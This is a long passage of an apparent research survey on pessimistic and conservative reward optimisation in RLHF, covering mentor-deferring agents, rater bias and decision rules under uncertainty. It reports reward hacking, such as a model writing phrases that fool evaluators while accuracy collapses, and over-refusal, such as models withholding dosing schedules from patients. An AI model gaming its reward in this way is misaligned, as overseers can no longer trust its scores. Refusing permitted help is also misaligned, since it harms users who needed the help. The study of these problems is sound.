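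Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy for a given budget. When the budget is too small to allow only top-scoring responses, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(\hat r(y)-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ for responses that score above a threshold $t$ and zero for the rest. As $\alpha$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and the policy approaches a quantilizer.

Limiting the learned reward does not necessarily protect the true one, so their experiments add useful evidence. They trained a small language model on scores raised to powers of up to 10, which created heavy tails artificially, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Higher orders reduced the inflation of extreme scores and kept the two reward models in better agreement than a KL penalty did. The experiments show what happens if heavy tails arise, but they don't measure how often heavy tails occur in practice.

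### An agent that defers to a mentor

A ratio cap requires a distribution to sample from and limits harm on average. But an agent that acts over a long period may make an irreversible mistake, and its developers may not have a list of mistakes to avoid. Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an idealised agent for this case in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

The agent has a posterior over a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the entire history. At every step, it adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined posterior weight exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models, where value is the discounted sum of future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

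To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates the reward that the sampled mentor would get in the sampled world. The real mentor chooses the next action if that reward exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero.

The main theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not happened yet. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a model that matches it until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of that model, then with probability at least

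$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor's action causes it or it never happens.

The models $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so data seen before then cannot change the ratio of their weights. As with the Bayesian guardrail, the weight of the true model $\mu$ probably never falls far below its starting value, so neither does the weight of $\mu_E$. This keeps $\mu_E$ among the models that the agent considers if $\beta$ is close enough to 1. Any policy that causes $E$ immediately then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none it asks the mentor.

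The developer doesn't have to describe $E$ or know that it is bad, but the list of world-models must contain the true world and a version of it in which reward drops to zero after $E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a computer could run within given limits. The theorem covers events that a computer could detect within related limits. The actual rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, so that zero is always worse than anything the agent has experienced.

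A strong guarantee can require extreme pessimism. Suppose that, after the agent has watched the mentor for a long time, the true model starts with a weight of one half, and $\mu_E$ has a millionth of that weight because it also has to specify the event. A 95% guarantee then requires $1-\beta$ to be at most 0.000000025, so the agent has to plan for the worst case over models that cover 99.9999975% of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this is intractable to compute except for very simple lists of models.

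The guarantee applies to every unprecedented event, so it also stops the agent from being the first to do something good. It no longer covers an event once that event has occurred. If the mentor takes a dangerous action once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it every day, whereas a quantilizer would still have to keep it rare. Cohen and Hutter illustrate this freedom with a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, where heads gives twice the reward. However cautious the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

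The agent's expected future reward is proven to eventually match or exceed the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks for help is proven to approach zero. This guarantee doesn't compare the agent with the best policy or a reward maximiser. It uses the rewards that the agent observes, which may differ from $r^*$, and it sets no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

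### Regret bounds when mistakes are irreversible

Without help, no agent can guarantee small regret in a world with traps. Suppose one of two identical doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Any rule for choosing a door is wrong with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two arrangements, so its expected regret there is at least $T/2$ after $T$ steps. An agent can avoid this loss by deferring to a mentor who knows the right door. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2019 result by Kosoy that bounds the regret of an agent with an expert mentor when there are finitely many possible worlds.

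*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) extends such bounds to much more general worlds. It replaces the worst case with an ordinary Bayesian average but changes the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the agent's prior allows rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below. To learn from what the mentors do, it also hands over control at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for a period that slowly lengthens.

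If the prior includes the true world, the agent's regret over $T$ steps relative to the best of its mentors grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, so the average regret per step approaches zero. Under the safety theorem, the agent's own policy never triggers an event with a simple description before a mentor has triggered it. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this guarantee doesn't weaken as the world becomes more complex, but it might not cover a catastrophe that takes a long description to specify.

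With one mentor, $L = 10$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ on the true world, the regret bound does not improve on the trivial bound until about 75 trillion steps. The agent also needs a lot of help from the mentor. With the same discount factor, random handovers alone give the mentor about 70% of the steps around step one million, and about 4% around step one trillion.

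Regret here compares the agent with the mentors starting from the agent's current situation. If an earlier action has destroyed most of the possible reward, an agent that does as well as a mentor could from there has no further regret. Protection against irreversible damage therefore has to come from the safety theorem and from mentors who avoid such damage.

Any real system would also replace the ideal Bayesian predictor with a trained one. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, bounds the resulting error in a policy's estimated return. Let $\eta$ be the trained predictor's divergence from the ideal one over a training run, in bits, and let $\delta$ be the probability that the ideal model gives to the policy entering situations it reaches more than $c$ times as often as the training data do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error is at most

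$$\delta + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

For $c = 100$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the second term is 0.19. Planning can make $\delta$ large because it favours situations where the predictor is too optimistic, which the training data may rarely include. Suwandi also constructs a case in which an approximate agent that calls the mentor at the same times as the ideal agent is still not guaranteed to avoid the same events.

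## When the true reward lies outside the assumed uncertainty

A quantilizer's limit on harm holds whatever the true reward $r^*$ is, but statistical guarantees of minimum return, improvement or bounded regret all require a confidence set that contains $r^*$. Banerjee and colleagues' theorem on failure probabilities requires errors that average zero. Both premises fail if the people who supplied the data keep making the same mistake.

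Suppose policy B often states guesses as facts, and raters who can't check the facts reward its confidence. They rate its responses at 0.60 on average, but its true return is 0.30, so the stated minimum of 0.55 is false. If A's true return is 0.50, a developer who follows the pessimistic rule replaces A with B, which is worse by 0.20. The data don't show this, because B's interval correctly predicts how the same raters would score B in future.

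### Sampling error and systematic error

Let $\tilde r$ be the reward function that unlimited feedback from the same raters would produce. The error in the learned reward then has two parts:

$$\hat r - r^* = \underbrace{(\hat r - \tilde r)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(\tilde r - r^*)}_{\text{systematic error}}.$$

More data shrink the first part but not the second. With a hundred times as many ratings, B's margin would fall from 0.05 to 0.005 and its lower limit would rise from 0.55 to 0.595, even further from 0.30. With unlimited data on every response, all the margins would be zero, so the pessimistic policy and the plug-in maximiser would be the same policy, and it would maximise $\tilde r$ instead of $r^*$.

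With enough data, even a small bias makes a confidence interval likely to miss the true reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a shared bias that moves raters' preference between two responses from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley–Terry model, this shifts the fitted difference in reward by $\ln(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12. With 100 comparisons, a 95% interval still contains the true difference about 91% of the time, because sampling error is large relative to the bias. With 1,000 comparisons it does so only 52% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never.

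*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) excludes sampling error by analysing the reward that unlimited comparisons would produce. That reward can still favour responses that agree with the user, and a single measure of the labellers' bias determines whether it does.

### How the guarantees degrade

Suppose the confidence set doesn't contain $r^*$ but does contain a function $r$ that is nearly right, in the sense that $|J^*(\pi) - J_r(\pi)| \le \eta$ for every available policy. The number $\eta$ is the largest bias per episode that the confidence set fails to cover. (If the bias is at most $b$ at each of $H$ steps, $\eta$ is at most $Hb$.)

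A guaranteed minimum $L$ applies to $J_r$, so the minimum true return is lower by $\eta$:

$$J^*(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_r(\hat\pi) - \eta \;\ge\; L - \eta.$$

A comparison between two policies can be wrong about both. If $G$ is the guaranteed gain over the baseline when the set is valid, then

$$J^*(\hat\pi) - J^*(\pi_b) \;\ge\; \big[J_r(\hat\pi) - \eta\big] - \big[J_r(\pi_b) + \eta\big] \;\ge\; G - 2\eta.$$

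By the same steps, the regret bound $2w(\pi_c)$ becomes $2w(\pi_c) + 2\eta$. The full $2\eta$ is added only if the raters overrate one policy by $\eta$ and underrate the other by $\eta$. If the raters only overrate, at most $\eta$ is added.

In the running example, $\eta = 0.25$ lowers B's guaranteed minimum to 0.30, which is its true return. The guaranteed gain over A falls from 0.03 to −0.47. An $\eta$ of 0.015 is enough to reduce the guaranteed gain to zero, so the claim of improvement is much more fragile than the claim of a minimum return.

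Staying close to the baseline limits how much the new policy's gain can be overstated, because bias cancels on the probability that both policies give to the same responses. If no response's reward is biased by more than $\eta$, and the new policy moves a share $t$ of the baseline's probability to other responses, the gain is overstated by at most $2t\eta$. If the policy moves a tenth of the probability, this bound is $0.2\eta$.

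*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies a related problem, in which several sources of preferences may deviate from the true reward by a limited total amount. It proves upper and lower bounds on regret that scale the same way with that amount, so no algorithm can remove the dependence.

The comparison of failure probabilities can't be corrected in a similar way, because bias can reverse it. When the learned rewards are centred on the wrong values, the variance-aware policy can be the more likely of the two to fall below the baseline, as the earlier three-response example showed.

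### Why the same feedback cannot reveal the bias

A developer might hope to estimate $\eta$ from the data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this is impossible when all the judges share the error. Leaving out constants for each prompt, write judge $j$'s score for a response as $q + e_j$, where $q$ is the response's true quality and $e_j$ is the judge's error. Take any function $h$ of the response that averages zero. Then

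$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

If true quality were $q + h$ and every judge's error were $e_j - h$, every score would stay the same, so no calculation that uses only the scores can separate quality from shared error.

The same argument applies to human raters. Their ratings of B are the same whether B is worth 0.60 and they are accurate, or B is worth 0.30 and they overrate it by 0.30. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons can't distinguish these cases if the same kind of raters made those comparisons. The data determine only the sum of quality and bias, so a Bayesian must rely on the prior to divide it between them.

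Disagreement within an ensemble also fails to reveal errors that all its models share. If each model's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u_j$, the spread of the scores depends only on the $u_j$. Averaging the scores reduces the independent part but leaves $c$ unchanged, and taking the lowest score doesn't correct for $c$ either.

### Early experiments with ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported very good results for pessimism. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled pairs of responses in place of people. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models, identical except for their random seeds, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels at random.

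Neither pessimistic rule showed over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 drafts. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or about 75% higher when some training labels were flipped. Plain averaging over-optimised in the runs with flipped labels. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, while a single reward model needed one 20 times as large, which clearly reduced performance.

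The gold model both generated the labels and scored the results, so the labels had no systematic error by that standard. Random flips move every preference towards 50–50 without reversing any. The experiment shows that pessimism can work despite noisy labels and differences between training runs, but it couldn't show what happens when raters are consistently wrong.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. The models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but when two with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 drafts, their top-scoring drafts differed more than half the time.

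Ensembles of five reward models helped, especially when the members had different pretraining. On a summarisation task, best-of-N with such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a single reward model. But all the members shared some faults. After training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and they left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty for disagreement would not have prevented them.

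### More recent evidence of shared mistakes

Models from different developers share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With $k$ judges and average correlation $\rho$, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

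$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

which is about 2.2 for this panel. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time.

Reward models also share the fault in the running example. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art, on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Three of the five models came from the same training pipeline, so the five results are not independent.

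*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that score each step of an argument. These models score plausible but wrong steps too highly. Such overestimates do more damage than underestimates because optimisation favours whatever the model overrates, while underestimates mainly slow learning.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show how training can exploit these shared errors. They trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it according to the probability that an evaluator would judge its answer correct. Accuracy first rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging over four different evaluators made the reward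 smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The experiment didn't test the lowest-score rule directly, but the model had found patterns that most of the evaluators endorsed.

Afrin and Shihab compared pessimistic rules with plain averaging, using five reward models to score 32 drafts for each of 120 mathematics problems. Ranking drafts by their average score selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Ranking by the lowest of the five scores and applying an uncertainty penalty each did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within chance. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%, so most of the shortfall came from errors that none of these rules could correct.

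### Pessimism built into the reward

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic. Their method, PET, repeatedly uses the current reward model to select the best of 64 drafts, then adjusts the model to lower the selected drafts' scores relative to those of a reference policy's drafts, while still fitting the human comparisons. They prove a regret bound against every best-of-N policy that the data cover, assuming that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the true reward generated the comparisons.

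That assumption excludes biased raters. A function that scored B at 0.30 would fit the raters' comparisons badly, and the method would reject it more firmly with more data.

On a summarisation task without a KL penalty, a policy trained on the ordinary reward model beat human summaries only 7.2% of the time, compared with 40.8% for one trained on the pessimistic reward model. With a KL penalty, however, the policy trained on the ordinary model reached 40.2%. The pessimistic model therefore removed the need for the penalty but hardly improved on the ordinary model's best result.

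Yu and colleagues' pessimistic best-of-N method, which penalises unusual responses, prevented most of the decline in accuracy on school mathematics, but on the harder BigBench-Hard tasks accuracy still fell well below its peak. Such a penalty can catch errors on unusual responses, but it would not catch confident falsehoods if they were common among the typical responses used to train it.

### Whether the evaluation could reveal a shared bias

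An experiment can detect a systematic error only if its measure of true reward doesn't contain the same error. Using a separate model as the judge is not enough if that model learned from the same labels or produced them.

| Experiment | Source of the learned reward | Measure of true reward | Could it reveal a shared bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Labels from the gold model | The same gold model | Not a bias in the labels |
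| Eisenstein and colleagues, first judge | Mostly human comparisons | A larger model trained on the same data | Only in part |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, second judge | Mostly human comparisons | PaLM 2, which had not seen the reward data | Yes, unless PaLM 2 shares it |
| Banerjee and colleagues, prompted models | A language model's range of scores | The midpoint of that range | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues, ensemble | Ten reward models | A separate, larger reward model | Only if the larger model does not share it |
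| Xu and colleagues, summaries | Human comparisons | A separate Qwen model | Yes, unless Qwen shares it |
| Xu and colleagues, film reviews | Labels from a language model | The same language model | No |
| Rentschler and Roberts | One or four evaluator models | Answer key | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | A reward model | Answer key | Yes |

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking as a judge than did a judge trained on the same data as the reward models. This suggests that the second judge shared some of the reward models' errors.

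The clearest evidence comes from tasks with answer keys, where pessimism can prevent much of the damage in some cases and little in others. But answer keys exist mainly for questions with short, checkable answers, where developers have the least need for a learned reward.

### Restoring a valid guarantee

The best reply to this is that developers can widen the confidence set or collect better feedback. Widening is simple if the developer can defend a value of $\eta$, but subtracting the same $\eta$ from every policy's lower limit doesn't change how the policies rank, so the pessimistic rule still chooses B, with a lower guarantee. The rule that maximises the smallest gain over the baseline instead keeps A whenever $\eta$ is above 0.015. If the raters were right about B, keeping A yields 0.10 less than choosing B would.

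Trusted ratings are more informative if the raters can check the facts and the ratings cover the new policy's own responses. Suppose experts rate 100 of B's responses on a scale from 0 to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% upper limit on B's true return is their average rating plus 0.12, which is typically about 0.42. That is enough to refute the stated minimum of 0.55 and to show that B is worse than A.

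Ruling out small biases takes many more ratings, about 6,700 to reduce the same margin to 0.015. Cheap automatic judges can replace some of them, but Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues (2025) showing that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

Trusted labels can improve training even when there are far too few to certify anything. Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training prompts, which largely prevented the collapse in accuracy. By contrast, Afrin and Shihab derived a certificate that limits the errors best-of-N can exploit, and found that 80 labelled pairs of responses were too few for the certificate to be useful. They estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs. The certificate also requires two measures of quality with unrelated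 errors. The two learned judges they tried had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Developers who know what the bias is can sometimes remove it directly. Fein and colleagues identified a direction in each reward model's internal representation that corresponds to expressions of doubt. Removing this direction took little labelled data and reduced the preference for confident wrong answers. The same approach did not work well for flattery. Corrections can also go too far. Some newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones.

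If developers know only where the raters are unreliable, they can concentrate their questions there. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses a learner that can consult an oracle which flags situations where raters are unreliable. Real developers rarely have such an oracle, but they may know, for example, that raters struggle with medical questions.

A further option is to train a policy, see what it does, and then correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward. They train a policy on it, ask for comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, use them to fit a correction to the reward, and repeat. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. They also prove a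 regret bound in a simple setting for a version of the method with extra exploration, and this bound matches earlier work up to constants.

This works well when a mistake is obvious once it happens. In one of the paper's examples, a reward for high average speed could lead self-driving cars to block a motorway's slip roads, and anyone watching would prefer the reference policy. But the theorem assumes that comparisons follow the true reward, and the experiments generated them that way. If raters can't tell that B's confident answers are false, asking them to compare more of B's answers with A's will only repeat the original mistake.

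## When reward-conservative policies cause more harm

A conservative policy can cause more harm than a maximising one even when its confidence set is valid. Whether this is consistent with the theorems depends on what "more harm" means.

"More harm" can mean a lower return in the actual world. Every statistical guarantee in the earlier sections allows this, as when a pessimistic method chooses B in the running example and C turns out to be better.

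More harm can also mean a lower return averaged over the developer's beliefs. If those beliefs are right, a conservative rule can at best match the Bayesian maximiser, but it may do better or worse than a plug-in maximiser.

Causing more harm can also mean having a lower worst-case return. By definition, a pessimistic policy's worst-case return over its own confidence set is at least as high as the maximiser's. Its worst-case regret can still be larger, as B's is. Its worst-case return can also be lower than the maximiser's over a set that includes harms its own set leaves out.

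### A treatment with an uncertain death rate

Suppose that 30 of every 100 untreated patients die. A new treatment has an estimated death rate of 20%, with a valid range of 5% to 35% for the true rate. The worst-case rule withholds the treatment because it could lead to 35 deaths per hundred patients rather than 30. If the estimate is right, ten more patients per hundred die than would have with treatment, even though the guarantee of at most 30 deaths still holds.

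Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, contrasts this rule with minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here is the number of additional deaths compared with the better option.

| Choice | Deaths per 100 if the treatment's rate is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 35% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 30 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
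| Treat everyone | 5 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Treat five in six | 9.2 | 21.7 | 34.2 | 4.2 |

Under minimax regret, the clinic treats everyone if all patients must get the same care. If it can divide its patients, it treats a fraction $x/(x+y)$ of them, where $x = 25$ is the most deaths per hundred patients the treatment could prevent and $y = 5$ is the most it could cause. The largest regret is then $xy/(x+y)$, or about 4.2. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that without division the largest regret is the smaller of $x$ and $y$, here 5. But if the estimate is right, dividing the patients leads to 1.7 more deaths per hundred than treating everyone.

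Several rules that could all be called cautious therefore disagree about the same facts.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Best worst-case survival | Withhold |
| Best worst-case gain over a clinic that does not treat | Withhold |
| Best worst-case gain over a clinic that already treats | Treat |
| Smallest largest regret, same care for everyone | Treat |
| Fewest expected deaths, taking the estimate as the posterior mean | Treat |

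The second and third rows show the same rule, which underlies safe policy improvement. Under this rule the clinic continues whatever it does now, because starting treatment could cause 5 extra deaths per hundred patients and stopping it could cause 25.

The worst-case rule withholds the treatment whenever the top of its range is above 30%, and withholding causes more deaths on average whenever the expected rate is below 30%. The rule does more harm than treating only when both conditions hold. Minimax regret withholds only if the midpoint of the range is above 30%. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds the same pattern when a planner knows how well off people are now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how they voted on a new policy. The worst-case rule keeps the old policy even if 99% voted for the new one, since the other 1% might lose everything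 while the majority gains almost nothing. Minimax regret adopts the new policy if the share in favour exceeds people's present average welfare, so at an average of 0.6 the new policy needs more than 60% of the vote.

Minimax regret can also lead to more deaths. Suppose 30% of patients die without treatment, and the death rate with treatment could be anywhere from 0% to 55%, with an expected value of 40%. The largest possible regret would be 25 percentage points for treating and 30 for withholding treatment. A doctor following the rule would therefore treat, and on average ten more patients per hundred would die.

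### Rules that ignore the evidence

More data would help a developer who recomputes the confidence set. Under the worst-case rule, treatment starts once the upper limit falls below 30%. If the margin is due to sampling error and the estimate stays at 20%, reaching that point takes a little over twice as much data.

Under a stricter version of the rule, we choose a complete plan for turning data into decisions before seeing the data, and judge each plan by its average outcome in the worst case. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that keeping the status quo whatever the data show can then be optimal. This holds if the status quo's worst outcome is just as bad when we consider only the cases where the new policy is no improvement. A status quo with a known death rate of 30% satisfies this automatically. If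 the treatment's true death rate is 35%, any plan that sometimes treats has an average death rate above 30%, while never treating gives exactly 30% in every case. Never treating therefore has the best worst case, even when the data come from a trial of a million patients.

Medical practice has a milder version of this problem in the convention, which Manski criticises, of keeping the existing treatment unless a trial shows a statistically significant improvement. Trials usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a better one, and the test does not account for how many deaths each mistake causes. If 5% to 35% is a 95% interval with normal errors, the improvement is not significant, but with a flat prior the treatment has about a 90% chance of being better than none.

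Minimax regret responds to data, but it may not give a single answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that infinitely many rules can be optimal when even unlimited data would leave great uncertainty about whether a policy helps. In their example, a planner extrapolates a policy's effect from a similar country. With their parameter values and an estimated effect of 20, one optimal rule gives the policy to everyone and another gives it to about 92% of people.

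### Uncertainty is not danger

In the treatment example, the uncertain option might really have been worse, but a penalty on uncertainty can have the same effect when the developer has little reason to expect danger. Suppose a familiar policy has an estimated return of 0.20 ± 0.02 and an unfamiliar one 0.60 ± 0.45. The lower limits are 0.18 and 0.15, so a pessimistic rule picks the familiar policy, which lowers the expected return by 0.40 if the estimates are unbiased given the data. In general, a rule that subtracts $k$ margins from each estimate picks the familiar policy when the gap between the estimates is less than $k$ times the gap between the margins.

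Whether avoiding an unfamiliar option is a mistake depends on why it is unfamiliar. Avoiding it is usually a mistake when the data contain mostly bad options, as in the bandit problems where Xiao and colleagues found that optimism performs better, or when nobody has tried a good option, as in half of Ni and colleagues' one-sided bandit cases.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty in *UBP2*, using simulated robot arms that learn their reward from comparisons. During training, their planner adds a bonus for uncertain plans so that the robot tries things it can learn from. Evaluation normally uses no bonus, but in an additional experiment on four of the ten tasks, they reversed its sign during evaluation so that the planner avoided uncertain plans.

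| Task | Success, normal evaluation (%) | Success, uncertainty penalised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Press a coffee machine's button | 86.2 | 51.0 |
| Open a tap | 89.5 | 85.9 |
| Sweep an object into a target | 36.4 | 6.4 |
| Open a drawer | 77.7 | 30.8 |

Nabail and colleagues speculate that the uncertainty estimates are useful for exploration but are not a reliable sign of risk. The data can't confirm this. The penalty covered uncertainty about the reward, the robot's movements and the long-run value of each plan, and the experiment didn't separate their effects. For movements and long-run value, the estimates also included ordinary randomness. The weights came from a procedure designed for exploration, so a smaller penalty might have done less damage. Three of the four penalised results have standard errors of 20 to 24 points.

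The experiment also measured success, not harm. A robot that leaves a drawer closed has failed at its task but may not have hurt anyone. The results show that penalising uncertainty can reduce task success, but they are evidence of greater harm only for tasks where failure is itself harmful.

### Settling for a known zero

Laroche and colleagues found a more extreme case in their gridworld experiments. The only reward was 1 for reaching a corner of the grid. The existing policy had a return of 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. A policy that maximised its worst-case return stayed near the centre, where the data were most plentiful, instead of going to the corner. It did worse on average than the plug-in maximiser. In the worst 1% of runs its results were too low to appear on the graph, even though Laroche and colleagues had used the best of several settings for it.

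As a simplified example, suppose the agent is at the centre, four moves from the goal, and moves always succeed. Rewards are known to within 0.01 per step at the centre and to within 0.3 per step on the way to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying forever has a worst-case return of −0.20. Heading for the goal has a true return of 0.86 but a worst-case return of −0.26, because the possible losses along the way add up to more than the reward at the goal. The agent therefore stays at the centre and earns nothing, since staying has the better worst-case return.

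The confidence set in this calculation is poorly chosen because it includes negative rewards, which the real task does not have. If it excluded them, heading for the goal would always score at least as well as staying.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a simpler method that penalises rarely seen actions. This method also ignored the goal when the penalty weight was 0.004 or more, and it behaved like the plug-in maximiser when the weight was 0.002 or less. At 0.003 it had one of the best average returns, though it still produced some disastrous policies on small data sets. A developer who can't test policies in the real environment would have trouble finding that setting.

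### Harm from refusing to act

Some conservative rules favour inaction because they leave out the harm it causes. Suppose that answering a medical question has a 5% chance of causing 10 units of harm, and that refusing causes the patient 2 units of harm for certain. Answering causes 0.5 units on average, so it is the better choice. But if the training penalty counts harm from refusals at only a fraction $w$ of its real size, refusing scores better whenever $2w < 0.5$, or $w < 0.25$. At $w = 0$, refusing scores better no matter how much harm it causes.

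*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) measured both kinds of harm in six language models, using 60 clinical scenarios. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days' supply left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks how to reduce the dose. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule in all five responses, but gave one every time when a psychiatrist asked about the same case.

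All five refusals still included a warning against stopping suddenly and suggestions for getting an emergency prescription. The schedules given to the psychiatrist were not clearly safe, because ten days is too short for a full reduction, as all five responses acknowledged.

In eight pairs of such scenarios, five models took 69% of the recommended steps that were likely to conflict with safety training when a patient asked, and 82% when a doctor asked. For other steps, the figures were 71% and 73%. This suggests that the models withheld some information they had. But Gringras chose scenarios in which caution and good care conflict, and Claude Opus 4.6 was both the evaluator and one of the models tested. When a different model judged the responses, the overall gap in omission harm between patients and doctors fell from 0.38 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 4, and Claude's gap almost disappeared.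 The study measured the content of answers, not patient outcomes.

Gringras suggests that training penalises harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all. The study didn't confirm this, because models with more safety training did not show clearly larger gaps. With only five models, though, it could have detected only a very strong relationship.

*AOR-Bench* (2026) reports a related problem in models that accept speech. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of spoken requests that sound harmful but are harmless in context, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Instructions that stressed safety raised refusals further, in some cases to 100%. These figures don't measure the harm the refusals cause. Neither study tested a policy that maximises a lower confidence limit, so both are evidence about caution in language models generally and not about the theorems.

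### Paying for certainty

A pessimistic agent favours inaction only when the results of inaction are well known, and it favours a drastic step when that step has the more predictable result.

Suppose doctors find a growth that is probably harmless. Without surgery, an estimated 3 in 100 patients die, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 12. Surgery is known to kill 8 in 100. Under the worst-case rule, the doctors operate on everyone because 8 is less than 12, and on average five more patients per hundred die than if they had waited. Under minimax regret, they wait, because the largest regret is 7 deaths per hundred for operating and 4 for waiting. The worst-case rule causes more expected deaths than waiting when the death rate from surgery lies between the expected rate without surgery and the top of that rate's range.

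The rule that accepts five deaths for a predictable result assigns no value to information. Even a free and perfect test of how dangerous the growth is would leave the worst case at 8 deaths, because the test might show that surgery is necessary. For the new treatment, the worst case is likewise 30 deaths with or without a trial. Minimax regret does assign value to information. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* measures that value by how much learning lowers the smallest achievable maximum regret. For the treatment, learning the exact death rate would lower that regret from 4.2 to zero.

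An agent whose penalty falls as it learns can have an incentive to harm people to get information it won't use. Suppose it loses 0.1 points per step for as long as it is unsure what people want, over 100 steps, and could settle the question at once by an intrusive investigation that leaves people 5 points worse off. The investigation avoids 10 points of penalty, so the agent's score rises by 5 after subtracting the harm, even if the answer would not change anything the agent does. The agent gains in this way whenever the total penalty removed is larger than the harm done by removing it.

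Penalties on side effects are a formal example of caution leading an agent to intervene. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that an agent penalized for irreversible departures from the world's starting state has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. For instance, eating a meal is irreversible. If the agent loses 10 points for an irreversible change and 1 point for acting, it would score higher by taking someone's meal away than by letting them eat it.

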